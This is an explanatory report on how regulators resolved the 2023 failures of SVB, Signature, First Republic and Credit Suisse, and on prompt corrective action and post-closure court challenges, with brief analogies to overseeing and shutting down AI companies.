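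On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it needed to raise money to cover billions of dollars in losses. On Thursday, depositors withdrew $42 billion in a few hours, according to Senate testimony by Treasury official Liang (2023). The FDIC learned that day that the bank might fail. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve told lawmakers that customers were expected to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday (Axios, *Key takeaways from first major Silicon Valley Bank collapse hearing*, 2023). Together, the two sums equal about four-fifths of the bank's deposits at the end of 2022.

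California's bank regulator closed SVB on Friday morning. Regulators usually wait until the evening, but SVB would have faced a day of withdrawals that it couldn't pay.

Closing a bank in the middle of the day can leave its trading partners unpaid. In 1974, German regulators closed Herstatt Bank during the German working day, before American markets opened. Herstatt had already received currency from its trading partners but had not yet paid them for it, and banks around the world held back payments until they knew they would get their money. Zhang suggests that a resolution plan could avoid this by setting the closing time in advance. At SVB, however, the depositors' run determined when the bank closed.

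With one day to prepare, the FDIC fell back on a deposit payoff. It set up a temporary Deposit Insurance National Bank and moved the insured deposits there. The other 88 percent of deposits became claims on the receivership. Many uninsured depositors were companies with wages to pay, and they spent the weekend not knowing how much of their money they would get back, or when.

The FDIC abandoned this arrangement within two days. On Sunday evening, the government announced it would protect every depositor. The FDIC moved all the deposits and nearly all the assets to a bridge bank, which opened on Monday. On March 26, it sold the business to First Citizens, which took on the deposits and bought about $72 billion of assets at a discount. The FDIC agreed to share any losses on the commercial loans.

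### What SVB's plan had foreseen

In the plan it filed in 2022, SVB called its own failure an "unlikely event" and gave the FDIC several options, including selling the bank whole or in parts. The outcome broadly matched one of these options, since another bank took over the deposits and many of the assets, but the FDIC already knew without the plan that it could sell a failed bank.

The plan lacked the details that would have made a quick sale easier. It didn't list potential buyers for the whole bank or identify particular loan portfolios and businesses to sell, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024). It also left out how much cash the bank would need in a crisis and how the bank would communicate with the public.

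Timing partly explains these weaknesses. The FDIC normally takes about four months to review a plan and then tells the bank what to improve, but SVB failed before the FDIC had finished reviewing its plan. If the FDIC had not paused plan collection between 2018 and 2021, SVB would probably have filed its first plan in 2019. The case is therefore weak evidence of how useful a plan would be after several rounds of corrections.

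The FDIC division that runs receiverships did not get access to SVB's plan until March 9, the day before the bank closed, so even a good plan would have reached it late.

### The systemic risk exception

To protect everyone at SVB and Signature, officials had to set aside the least-cost test by using the systemic risk exception.

Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception in writing. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, must then find that the cheapest resolution would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that the FDIC's proposed action would prevent or reduce the harm. Title II requires the same three approvals but also lets the company object in court first, a step the exception lacks, presumably because the bank is already in receivership.

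Most of the safeguards apply after the decision is made. The Secretary must notify the relevant congressional committees within three days and document the reasons, and GAO must review the decision. The FDIC must recover any loss through a special charge on banks. A recent law also requires the failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on how it supervised the bank, according to the Congressional Research Service.

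Officials had invoked the exception five times in 2008 and 2009, but never for a bank in receivership. For example, they guaranteed some of Citigroup's assets while it stayed open, and they guaranteed new debt issued by both healthy and weak banks. In 2010, Congress decided this was too broad and limited the exception to banks in receivership. SVB and Signature were the first such banks for which officials used it.

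Officials made the decision in roughly two days. Staff at the FDIC and the Federal Reserve contacted banks over the weekend to find out how much money was leaving and who was withdrawing it. They concluded that if uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature took losses, depositors elsewhere would run. Banks would then lend less to save cash, companies would miss payrolls, and investors would lose confidence in similar banks. Treasury staff heard that runs had already begun at other banks. Both boards voted unanimously for the systemic risk exception, and the Treasury Secretary invoked it on Sunday, March 12.

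The FDIC first estimated that SVB's failure would cost its fund $20 billion and Signature's $2.5 billion. It later revised these estimates to $16.1 billion and $2.4 billion, and attributed about $15.8 billion of the total to covering uninsured deposits, according to testimony republished by Compliance Alliance. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service put the cost of covering uninsured deposits at $16.7 billion. The FDIC charged this cost to 110 banks that each had more than $5 billion in uninsured deposits.

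These numbers give a rough idea of what the depositors would otherwise have lost. According to GAO, the FDIC moved $119 billion of deposits from SVB, 88 percent of them uninsured, and $88.6 billion from Signature, 67 percent of them uninsured:

0.88 × $119 billion + 0.67 × $88.6 billion ≈ $164 billion

$16.7 billion ÷ $164 billion ≈ 10%

Uninsured depositors would have lost about 10 cents on the dollar on average, which many companies could have survived. Regulators also worried that a company cut off from its money for even a short time might be unable to pay its staff. Similarly, a hospital or business that lost an AI system it depended on might cope with a somewhat worse replacement but not with a week without one.

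In principle, the FDIC could have advanced uninsured depositors most of their money on Monday and left them to bear the final loss. But it would have needed a reliable estimate of the banks' value by then, and depositors at other banks might still have rushed to withdraw their money to avoid losing 10 percent.

Nobody can be sure that the exception was necessary. GAO (2023) found that withdrawals from smaller banks slowed the following week and then stabilized. However, the cost of insuring against a default by similar regional banks kept rising until the end of March. On the same Sunday, the Federal Reserve also announced an emergency program that offered banks loans of up to a year. Banks owed about $74 billion under it by April 19, according to GAO. GAO concluded that the FDIC's actions had probably helped, but that it couldn't separate their effect from that of the loans.

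The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility that other banks might have coped without help and that officials acted too soon. It also points out that the rescue did lasting harm by giving large depositors less reason to care whether their bank is safe. The rescue did not cover SVB's and Signature's shareholders or bondholders, so investors in other banks still have a reason to pay attention to safety.

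### Signature and First Republic

New York's regulator closed Signature on Sunday, March 12, two days after the FDIC learned that it might fail. The exception was approved the same day, so the FDIC did not have to separate insured from uninsured depositors as it had at SVB. It moved all depositors straight to a bridge bank, and they had full access to their money on Monday. Eight days after the closing, Flagstar Bank agreed to take on most of the deposits and buy about $38 billion of assets.

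First Republic began losing large amounts of deposits on March 10, and the FDIC monitored it closely for seven weeks before starting to look for a buyer on April 27. On May 1, California's regulator closed it, and JPMorgan took over all its deposits and nearly all its assets the same day. First Republic was larger than SVB, with $229 billion in assets, but officials did not invoke the exception. Uninsured depositors lost nothing because the winning bid included their deposits. The FDIC estimated at the time that the failure would cost its fund $13 billion.

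Regulators could therefore sell a very large bank over a weekend in close to the normal way, though they had not been able to do this with SVB earlier that year. The extra weeks must have helped. But by May the government had already protected depositors at two banks, and the Federal Reserve was offering emergency loans to the others, so there was less panic when First Republic failed.

### Why the FDIC was unprepared

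Before 2023, the FDIC had drawn up a model timeline for the failure of a large regional bank. The FDIC Office of Inspector General compared it with what happened:

| Stage | Model timeline | SVB | Signature | First Republic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On watch | 270 days | 323 days | 345 days | None |
| Heightened monitoring | 180 days | None | None | 48 days |
| Final preparation | 90 days | 1 day | 2 days | 4 days |

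The FDIC had expected to start detailed work on a sale during heightened monitoring, a stage that SVB and Signature never reached. But it had kept both banks on watch, an earlier stage, for most of a year, and was supposed to use that time to update its plans and compare its options. The speed of the runs explains why the last steps were rushed, but not why so much of the earlier work was unfinished.

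One reason was a shortage of staff. In 2019, the FDIC had created a new division to handle banks with at least $100 billion in assets. At the end of February 2023, 28 of the 97 positions in the division's resolution branch were vacant. The division's instructions for closing a large regional bank were still drafts from August 2022, with 35 gaps that its staff had marked as high priority. For example, the division had no method for estimating the value of a bridge bank, and it needed that estimate for the least-cost test. Officials had judged that these gaps would not prevent a resolution and could wait for the annual review, but the banks failed before that review.

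The new division had also not shared its work widely. An older division still closed smaller banks and was expected to help with large ones, but most of its staff did not know the new instructions. In 2023 they used their own instead. The new instructions also left out two important jobs, the receiver-in-charge and the closing manager. People from the older division did both jobs because they knew from experience that they were necessary.

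Some preparations worked well. The FDIC had already agreed on standard documents with the OCC for chartering a bridge bank and had a program for finding executives, which helped it set up two bridge banks quickly with new chief executives. It also offered thousands of employees extra pay to stay. None of this depended on a plan for a particular bank, which lends some support to the FDIC's 2026 proposal to ask banks for fewer hypothetical strategies. But officials said they had been slow to respond because they had too little information about SVB's and Signature's staff, technology and operations, information that a good plan would have included.

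The FDIC made up for gaps in its own technology by relying on the failed banks' computer systems and staff. Officials who took over an AI company would probably depend even more on its engineers, and would need a way to keep them from leaving.

The inspector general made 11 recommendations, including regular training, joint exercises, and better coordination between the divisions. The FDIC accepted them all and planned to finish the work by June 30, 2026.

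### A sale in Britain and a merger in Switzerland

SVB's British business was a separate company with about £6.7 billion in deposits. On the evening of Friday, March 10, the Bank of England said it intended to ask a court to place the company in an insolvency procedure for banks. Depositors would have received up to £85,000 quickly and waited for anything above that. The Bank of England did not think the company performed any critical functions, so it saw no need for a more elaborate procedure.

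The Bank of England changed its plan for Silicon Valley Bank UK over the weekend. Before business opened on Monday, it used its resolution powers to sell the company to HSBC for £1. Depositors kept full access to their money, and taxpayers paid nothing. British officials had departed from their original plan too, but they switched to another procedure that the law already provided. They had used the same kind of power in 2009 to transfer much of Dunfermline Building Society to Nationwide. They also had a buyer big enough to absorb the whole company easily.

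Credit Suisse was a much harder case, although Swiss officials had planned a single point of entry resolution for it, like the one the FDIC intends for the largest American groups. In 2022, the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, called the bank's emergency plans "effective and ready to implement," but noted that some work on valuation and restructuring remained.

Years of scandals and poor results had weakened Credit Suisse, and SVB's failure set off a run on it. On Sunday, March 19, 2023, the Swiss authorities announced that UBS, the country's other giant bank, would take it over. Zhang describes how much the government did to make this happen. The central bank provided $108 billion in cash, and the government offered to cover $10 billion of losses. Credit Suisse's shareholders got no vote, and officials waived competition law and threatened to remove directors who objected to the terms.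 The authorities canceled $17 billion of Credit Suisse's bonds while its shareholders still received something, even though bondholders normally lose money only after shareholders have lost everything. The merged bank's balance sheet was about twice the size of Switzerland's annual economic output.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, reviewed these events later in 2023. In passages that Zhang quotes, it found that the Swiss authorities could have carried out the planned resolution. They preferred a merger because it offered immediate certainty. They worried about how to impose losses on shareholders and bondholders, how those losses would affect other banks, and whether customers would accept a rescued Credit Suisse as an independent bank.

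Canceling Credit Suisse's debts would have given it more capital but might not have stopped customers from leaving. They were leaving because they no longer trusted the bank, and UBS could offer them one they did trust.

A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2024 that years of mismanagement at Credit Suisse had caused its collapse. It criticized FINMA for relaxing the bank's capital requirements, but concluded that the authorities had prevented a global financial crisis in March 2023. Their choice is therefore easy to defend as a response to that weekend, but it left Switzerland with one enormous bank and no domestic rival large enough to take it over.

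### Were officials too scared to use the plans?

Zhang sees the events of 2023 as support for his two criticisms of the new procedures. The first is that they deal with one firm at a time. He compares a panic to a fire. Putting out a single burning house may save the neighborhood, but once the whole neighborhood is burning, saving one or two houses won't stop the fire. In 2008, the Federal Reserve calmed markets by lending to whole groups of firms, and it did something similar for banks in 2023. Zhang's main example of a tool that works on the whole system is deposit insurance.

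This seems right, but resolution can still be useful in a panic. As Zhang says, the FDIC can close small banks smoothly because deposit insurance keeps their customers calm. First Republic's sale also went through after the government had acted to support the whole banking system. Officials may need to provide that kind of support first and then resolve the failing bank.

Zhang's second criticism is that officials won't experiment during a panic, partly because they can't tell at first whether a bank's problems are its own or a sign of wider trouble. SVB had unusually many uninsured deposits and technology clients, but rising interest rates had reduced the value of every bank's bonds. Influential people were also demanding a rescue. On the day SVB closed, the investor David Sacks publicly called on the government to guarantee all its deposits before Monday. Under such pressure, officials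 "bail out first, rationalize later," Zhang writes in *The Mike Tyson Theory of Financial Regulation*.

SVB is weaker evidence than it seems that officials reject resolution when a large bank fails. SVB's plan assumed that the FDIC would become receiver and sell the bank, which is roughly what happened, although officials also guaranteed uninsured deposits. They could have used Title II only on SVB's parent company, not the bank. The parent was not one of the eight groups required to hold a minimum amount of long-term debt, so it might not have had enough debt for a single point of entry resolution.

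The Credit Suisse case supports Zhang's argument better, because the procedure was designed for banks like it and the plan was ready. Zhang calls the bank's troubles isolated, which would have made it a good candidate for resolution, but he also says that fears spreading from SVB triggered the run. So Swiss officials had reason to doubt that the problem would stay in one bank.

Officials may have been less afraid of new methods than of imposing losses that could start runs elsewhere. Using the systemic risk exception for banks in receivership was also new, and they agreed to it within a weekend. Zhang's examples of successful action on a single firm don't settle the question. When Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, nearly collapsed in 1984, the FDIC promised to protect all its depositors and creditors. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management ran into trouble in 1998, 14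 firms put in $3.6 billion to save it. Both interventions prevented wider damage, but neither showed that officials could make a large firm's creditors take losses without starting a panic.

Zhang wants Congress to lower the size at which the Dodd-Frank resolution rules apply from $250 billion to somewhere between $10 billion and $50 billion, so that officials can practice on smaller companies. A threshold of $25 billion would cover at least 85 bank holding companies. As a comparison, he cites the Federal Reserve, which took nine months to set up six emergency lending programs during the 2008 crisis but only two months to set up 13 during the COVID-19 pandemic, because it already had models to follow. He admits that Congress is unlikely to make the change.

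Lowering the threshold would make more companies write plans, but it would not make Title II easier to use. Title II has no minimum size, but it requires the Treasury Secretary to find that a company's failure would seriously harm financial stability. The Secretary could rarely make that finding honestly about a $25 billion company, so Congress would have to relax that requirement as well.

The British sale gives Zhang some support. Officials used resolution powers during an international panic, though on a small company and with a method they had used before. By then, the American government had promised to protect SVB's depositors, and the British officials imposed no losses on depositors. The sale shows that officials will use a familiar procedure under pressure if they can find a buyer, but it doesn't show whether they would do the same with a giant bank that nobody could buy.

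Closing small banks gives the FDIC practice that only partly prepares it for large failures. By Zhang's count, 373 banks with less than $10 billion in assets have failed since 2010, and none received special treatment. The staff who filled the missing jobs in 2023 had learned them at closings like these. But the FDIC Office of Inspector General found that some of the agency's methods, such as its process for securing a failed bank's computer systems, would be hard to scale up to a large bank. Small banks also have mostly insured depositors, so the FDIC learns little from closing them about how uninsured depositors at other banks would react to losses.

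This is a good reason to practice on medium-sized companies, as Zhang proposes, but they don't fail often. Even United Fidelity, the biggest failure since 2024, was well below his lowest threshold. Officials would have to get much of their practice from exercises, and before 2023 the FDIC was still developing its exercise program for large banks.

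## Is it cheaper to close a failing bank early?

Officials had a day to prepare for the closing of Silicon Valley Bank. A bank with bad loans usually declines for much longer, so its regulators must decide how long to wait for it to recover. The evidence mostly suggests that closing such banks early is cheaper. The savings are hard to estimate because nobody knows how a closed bank would have done if it had stayed open, and because the measure regulators rely on most tends to show trouble late.

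### What waiting cost in the savings and loan crisis

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, used short-term deposits to make fixed-rate home loans that lasted for decades. When interest rates rose around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old loans earned, and many became insolvent. Their federal insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), did not have enough money to close them all. Officials left many open and hoped that rates would fall. The odds were poor because homeowners refinance when rates fall, so a thrift gains less from a fall than it loses from an equal rise.

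Forbearance means giving a troubled institution time to recover instead of closing it. Between December 1982 and September 1986, 445 thrifts with less than the minimum 3 percent capital received forbearance, according to GAO's *Thrift Industry* (1987). Interest rates fell after 1982, but the number of insolvent thrifts grew steadily through 1985, according to GAO's *Thrift Industry* (1986).

The owners of an insolvent thrift that stays open have a strong reason to gamble. Suppose its assets and debts are both $100 million, so the owners have nothing left to lose. They can make an investment with a 30 percent chance of gaining $20 million and a 70 percent chance of losing $20 million. On average, the investment loses $8 million. But the owners keep any gain and the insurer covers any loss, so the gamble is worth $6 million to the owners and costs the insurer $14 million.

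Delaying closure can also hurt healthy competitors. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L Insurance Mess* argues that keeping insolvent thrifts open reduced the profits of surviving thrifts, which FSLIC also insured.

Finally, delay gives uninsured depositors time to withdraw their money. Ohlrogge (2025) found in *Why Have Uninsured Depositors Become De Facto Insured?* that uninsured deposits typically fall by more than half before a bank fails. The invented bank in the least-cost example has $800 million of insured deposits, $100 million of uninsured deposits and assets worth $780 million. If half the uninsured money is withdrawn before the closing, the insurance fund's loss in a payoff rises from $106.7 million to $112.9 million, even though the bank has lost nothing more.

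The best-known official estimate of the total cost of delay came from the Congressional Budget Office. Its director, Reischauer (1991), told a House task force that closing thrifts when they became insolvent could have halved the federal cost of their failures. The office expected the government to spend more than $220 billion on failed thrifts and banks between 1991 and 1996.

The hard part of such an estimate is separating the losses that delay caused from losses the thrift was already hiding. Suppose a thrift reports that its assets equal its debts, but the assets would sell for $15 million less. It stays open and eventually costs the insurer $25 million. Delay added only $10 million, but someone who trusted the thrift's books would blame delay for all $25 million. A critic accused the Budget Office of this mistake. The office replied in American Banker's *Budget office took pains in estimating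 bailout* that it had not made that calculation and that its original memo had warned against it.

The study of the "insurance mess" found that the cost of delay rose on average between 1985 and 1989, but not every year. An official who looked only at a year when it didn't rise could have concluded that waiting was working.

### Congress sets a trigger

GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the cause of the problem. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work with banks informally. GAO concluded that regulators could and should have acted more strongly with 37 of the banks, and proposed a "tripwire" system that would force them to act.

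Later that year, Congress created one, called prompt corrective action. Section 1831o of the U.S. Code sorts banks into five categories by their capital and requires harsher treatment as capital falls. The table uses the leverage ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by its average total assets. Banks must also meet ratios that count riskier assets more heavily, and failing any one of them puts a bank in a lower category. The percentages come from GAO's *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011).

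| Category | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | No dividends that would leave the bank undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% or more | The same, plus limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | A plan to rebuild capital, usually within 45 days; limits on growth; approval needed for acquisitions and new branches |
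| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | At least one stronger measure, such as a forced share sale or merger, a cap on deposit interest rates, or new managers; no executive bonuses without approval |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | FDIC permission needed for unusual transactions; normally a receiver or conservator within 90 days |

A company that controls an undercapitalized bank must guarantee the bank's recovery plan, up to 5 percent of the bank's assets. This gives the company a reason to take the plan seriously.

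A regulator can depart from the 90-day rule and try something other than receivership if it expects this to cost the insurance fund less in the long run, but it must write down its reasons and get the FDIC's agreement. The decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one. If the bank's capital is still critically low on average in the quarter that begins 270 days after it first became critically low, the regulator must appoint a receiver. To avoid this, the bank must have positive net worth, be profitable or have improving earnings, be reducing its share of bad loans, and have largely followed its recovery plan. The heads of the regulator and the FDIC must also certify that they do not expect the bank to fail.

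The point of closing a bank at 2 percent is to act while its owners still have some money in it. If the books were accurate and the assets sold for their book value, the insurance fund would lose almost nothing.

### Did the trigger work in time?

The 2008 financial crisis was the first serious test. GAO found that 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories between the start of 2006 and September 2010, and 270 of them failed. All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. Another 25 banks failed without ever being recorded as undercapitalized.

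The median loss was 27.7 percent of assets at banks that had gone through prompt corrective action and 29.1 percent at those that hadn't. The banks that hadn't gone through it tended to be larger and may have had more capital but less cash. After adjusting for such differences, GAO found that the procedure reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but this result could have been due to chance.

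*Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, found that regulators applied the rule and promptly closed the 117 banks that became critically undercapitalized. One quarter before failure, the median failed bank still reported equity of 1.76 percent of its assets, compared with minus 1.03 percent in the failures of 1980 to 1994. By the banks' reported figures, regulators were now closing them before the owners' money ran out.

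But the banks' books greatly overstated what their assets were worth. When the FDIC had outside specialists value the assets of 190 failed banks, the median estimate was 36 percent below the bank's own figure. Suppose regulators close a bank exactly at the 2 percent line, when it reports $100 million in assets and owes $98 million. If the assets sell for 36 percent less than reported, they bring in $64 million, and the fund and other creditors lose $34 million. The 36 percent figure is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes an immediate sale in a bad market, but even half that discount would take $18 million off the value of the assets, nine times the bank's remaining capital.

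Book capital lags because a bank usually records a loan at close to the amount owed until it accepts that the borrower won't pay in full. Managers have strong reasons to delay admitting this. The careless lending behind the loss may have happened years earlier, when it produced profits and made the bank look strong. At SVB, the lag came from bonds instead. Accounting rules let the bank carry many of them at roughly what it had paid, so it reported ample capital until the run.

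Other figures give earlier warning. GAO found that measures such as bad loans, earnings and cash helped predict failure one to two years ahead. A typical bank had a 2.8 percent chance of failing within a year, but a level of bad loans one standard deviation above average raised this to 7.8 percent. Kupiec (2016), in *Fixing prompt corrective action*, favors a ratio that shows how well a bank could absorb losses on its bad assets.

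The 90-day rule did have one clear benefit. FDIC officials told GAO that it gave them and potential buyers time to inspect a bank, which led to higher bids.

### The method of closing matters too

Ohlrogge's study suggests that a government can lose a lot of money even if it closes banks at the right time. He collected data on bank failures from 1934 to 2022. Failures cost the FDIC's fund an average of 10 percent of the failed banks' assets from 1992 to 2007 and 18.2 percent from 2008 to 2022, although the 1991 law applied in both periods.

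This rise is the basis of the $45 billion estimate that Gould cited against living wills, which is in 2023 dollars. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. By his count, failures since 2008 had cost $131 billion, including $38 billion for the three large banks of 2023. The other failures therefore cost about $93 billion. At the earlier rate, they would have cost:

$93 billion × 10 ÷ 18.2 ≈ $51 billion

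The difference is $42 billion. Ohlrogge attributes only $4 billion of his own $45 billion figure to protecting uninsured depositors and the other $41 billion to inefficiency. He thinks the FDIC relies too much on selling a failed bank whole, usually with a large subsidy, when it could often get more by selling the good and bad assets to different buyers. Whole-bank sales also protect uninsured depositors, who have lost money in only 6 percent of failures since 2008, compared with more than half between 1992 and 2007.

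He offers two explanations for the change but says he cannot prove either. In 2008, the FDIC may have had too few staff to handle so many failures any other way, and then continued out of habit after the crisis. It may also have started rescuing uninsured depositors without permission from Congress. He argues that it had done so twice before, until Congress intervened in 1951 and again in 1991.

Ohlrogge argues that the weaker condition of banks and their potential buyers after 2008 doesn't fully explain the higher costs. João Granja, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that failures cost more when potential buyers were short of capital. But even the failed banks with the strongest potential buyers in their study cost about 25 percent of assets, which Ohlrogge notes is far above his figure for the earlier period. Costs also stayed high long after the crisis, and the difference between the periods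 remained when he controlled for asset quality, insured deposits and the available bidders. In 1992, costs fell within months of the new law, although failures that year made up a larger share of the industry than those of 2008 and 2009 combined.

This is good evidence that something changed at the FDIC. The $41 billion figure is less certain. It is what remains after subtracting the gains to uninsured depositors, so any difference between the two periods that his controls missed would count as inefficiency.

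The lawyer Randall Guynn argues that the least-cost test already requires the FDIC to compare the cost of acting early with the cost of acting late, so the agency could spend insurance money to help a bank before it fails. That might save money, but it would revive the kind of assistance to open banks that Congress tried to restrict in 1991.

### How fast does a failed bank lose value?

A failed bank can keep losing value after it closes, partly because customers leave. The FDIC's Hill therefore prefers selling the bank over a weekend to putting it into a bridge bank, which he calls a "melting ice cube." In 2023, the FDIC also needed so much cash that it had to borrow from the Federal Reserve at a penalty rate, according to Orrick's *FDIC's Hill highlights lessons from large bank failures and resolution planning reforms* (2025). The FDIC has since been working on a way to raise money quickly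 against a failed bank's assets.

The value a failing bank loses is harder to measure than the deposits it loses. SVB spent two weeks as a bridge bank, and its failure cost the fund about 7.7 percent of the bank's assets. First Republic was sold directly to a buyer, and its failure cost about 5.7 percent. The difference fits Hill's view, but the two banks owned different assets and failed in different conditions, so it doesn't show how much the bridge bank added to the loss.

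Hill and Ohlrogge are mostly concerned with different banks, though Hill's preference seems to conflict with Ohlrogge's findings because a weekend sale often means selling nearly everything to one bank. Banks with $10 billion in assets or less caused 66 percent of the fund's losses from 2008 to 2022, and the FDIC often has weeks to prepare for their failure. A large bank in a run may lose more value from departing customers while officials look for separate buyers than it gains from better prices. The FDIC's plan to line up nonbank buyers for loans in advance could help both to keep customers and to get better prices.

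### Banks that might have recovered

Closing a bank that would have survived needlessly wipes out its owners and disrupts its customers. How often this would happen depends on what triggers closure. Of the 569 undercapitalized banks GAO studied, 30 were open and healthy by September 2010, 223 were open but still struggling, and 46 had closed or merged at little or no cost to the insurance fund. If regulators had closed every bank as soon as it became undercapitalized, they would have closed these 299, none of which failed during the period.

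The thrifts' record was similar. Of 237 that were insolvent by ordinary accounting standards in 1982, 68 had regained solvency by 1987, some by raising money from outside investors. Regulators had closed or merged 92, and 77 were still open and insolvent. Forbearance worked for a sizable minority, but the others could keep losing money for up to five more years.

Earlier triggers would produce more false alarms. The inspectors general counted 679 banks that examiners rated as problem banks but that never became undercapitalized. Since undercapitalized banks accounted for about 90 percent of failures, probably only a few dozen of these 679 failed. Early warning signs are therefore a good reason to inspect a bank or restrict its lending, but not to close it.

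Nobody has a comparable figure for critically undercapitalized banks, because regulators close them. Some might have found new investors if they had stayed open. But industry representatives told GAO that the rule can scare investors away, because investors know a closure would wipe out their money. The rule may therefore cause some banks to fail that would otherwise have survived.

### What rules and officials each get wrong

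A fixed trigger works only if its measure is reliable, and the people it is supposed to constrain may control that measure. In the 1980s, thrift regulators' own accounting rules kept losses off FSLIC's books. According to the study of forbearance, this protected top officials' reputations and careers. An AI company would probably produce many of the test results and incident reports that any shutdown trigger relied on, so officials would need some way to check them.

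Officials with discretion often see the problem but don't act. More than 80 percent of the banks that failed in GAO's 2011 study had been on a watch list, on average for more than a year. Examiners told the inspectors general that a bank's strong earnings and capital had seemed to limit what they could do about its risks. GAO found that supervisors had raised concerns about SVB and Signature as early as 2018. The Federal Reserve began work on an enforcement action against SVB in August 2022 but had not finished when the bank failed seven months later, according to regreport.info's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023).

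Congress had tried to solve this in 1991 by also setting standards for lending, management and pay, so that regulators could act before a bank lost money. In 1994 it gave regulators more freedom in how to use these standards. From 2006 to 2010, while hundreds of banks failed, the FDIC used the standards twice.

In 2024, GAO asked Congress to consider mandatory triggers based on something other than capital, such as interest rate risk, concentrated lending or poor management. But Hill told Congress in June 2026 that regulators had proposed giving management less weight in a bank's overall rating, so that examiners would concentrate on serious financial risks. Examiners can waste time on paperwork, but the inspectors general had found that concerns about management were among the earliest signs of a failing bank.

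The 90-day rule is a useful compromise, because officials can leave a bank open but have to keep justifying it. Regulators told GAO that the rule also made it easier for state authorities to close a bank when they were under heavy pressure to keep it open.

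## Can an entity be ended first and heard afterwards?

Regulators can close a bank quickly partly because the bank gets its hearing only after it is closed. American courts have accepted this since the 1940s. But by the time a judge rules, the receiver has usually sold the business, so even a bank that wins may get very little back.

### What a closed bank can still do

A national bank has 30 days to sue for the removal of its receiver, either in Washington or in the federal district of its home office. The relevant section of the U.S. Code requires the court to decide "upon the merits" and either dismiss the case or order the Comptroller to remove the receiver. The section provides no damages and no way to recover what the receiver has already sold.

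Congress added this right to the national bank law in 2006. An appeals court had already interpreted the same phrase, "upon the merits", in the law on thrifts to mean something much narrower than a full trial. In 1990, regulators seized Franklin Savings Association, a Kansas thrift. A federal judge held a trial, decided that the seizure was unjustified, and ordered the regulators to give up the thrift. The appeals court in Denver reversed in 1991, holding that the judge should have looked only at the regulators' own record and asked whether their decision was arbitrary. On that reading, a bank can't win by showing that its own accounts were somewhat more accurate than the regulators'.

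A challenge can also take much longer than a sale. Saratoga Savings and Loan, a California thrift, went to court after regulators seized it in November 1989. They put it into receivership on May 24, 1990, and the receiver disposed of most of its assets and debts eight days later. The court hearing Saratoga's challenge had still not ruled in March 1992, according to the Federal Circuit's *California Housing Securities Inc v. United States* (1992). While a challenge by Farmers State Bank of Kanawha, Iowa, was before the Iowa Supreme Court, its building became a branch of the bank that took over its deposits.

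Owners who can't get their bank back may ask for money instead. The owners of Golden Pacific National Bank, in New York's Chinatown, sought compensation for twenty years. The bank had sold customers yellow certificates that it treated as investments made on their behalf and kept off its books. After a tip, the Comptroller began a surprise inspection on June 17, 1985, and concluded that the certificates were deposits and that the bank lacked the assets to cover them. Officials were still preparing an order to stop the practice when rumors of the inspection started a run, so they closed the bank. By June 26, the FDIC (1985) had announced the transfer of the bank's insured deposits.

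The owners first sued for damages. A judge found that the Comptroller had not acted arbitrarily, and an appeals court held that the law that allows suits against the government for wrongful acts did not cover this kind of discretionary decision. The owners then argued that the government had taken their property and owed them compensation. The Federal Circuit rejected this claim in *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994), holding that even a mistaken closure would not be a taking. A mistake might violate the owners' right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure, but the Constitution's due process clause does not by itself require the government to pay compensation.

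By 1990, the receiver had repaid all the principal that Golden Pacific owed its creditors, according to the Department of Justice's *Golden Pacific Bancorp. v. FDIC* (2005). This doesn't by itself show that the bank had been solvent, because the FDIC calculated that the creditors were owed another $25.8 million in interest for the years they had waited. The receivership had only $12.6 million left, which went to the creditors, mostly to the FDIC itself, and left nothing for the owners.

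### Why a court can't stop the sale

Section 1821(j) of the banking laws largely prevents courts from freezing a closed bank's property to protect it until a case is over. With few exceptions, no court may "restrain or affect" the FDIC's use of its powers as receiver. *Telematics International Inc v. Nemlc Leasing Corporation* explains that Congress wanted the FDIC to gather and preserve a failed bank's assets quickly and without undue interruption.

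The bar can override an order that a court has already made. On August 13, 2009, a judge temporarily prohibited Colonial Bank from selling or transferring certain loans in a dispute with Bank of America. Alabama's banking department appointed the FDIC as Colonial's receiver the next day, and the FDIC asked the judge to lift the order. The judge instead issued a longer-lasting injunction, but the Eleventh Circuit threw it out. Bank of America had to file a claim with the receiver like other creditors.

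This works well enough when the person suing can accept money instead, but it offers no remedy to someone who wants only to prevent an act. In a case that reached the Fifth Circuit, a man named Ward had sued to stop the sale of a building without asking for damages. The trial judge dismissed the whole case, mainly because of section 1821(j).

Under the D.C. Circuit's *Nat'l Trust for Historic Pres. in the United States v. Fed. Deposit* (1994), the bar applies only as long as the receiver stays within the powers that the law gives it and the Constitution allows. A court could presumably step in if the FDIC tried to sell the property of a company it had never been appointed to run.

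If Congress copied section 1821(j) into a law on AI, a judge could not stop a receiver from deleting a model's weights while a lawsuit was pending. The owner could still claim money, but a court could not restore the model if no copy remained.

### Why the hearing can wait

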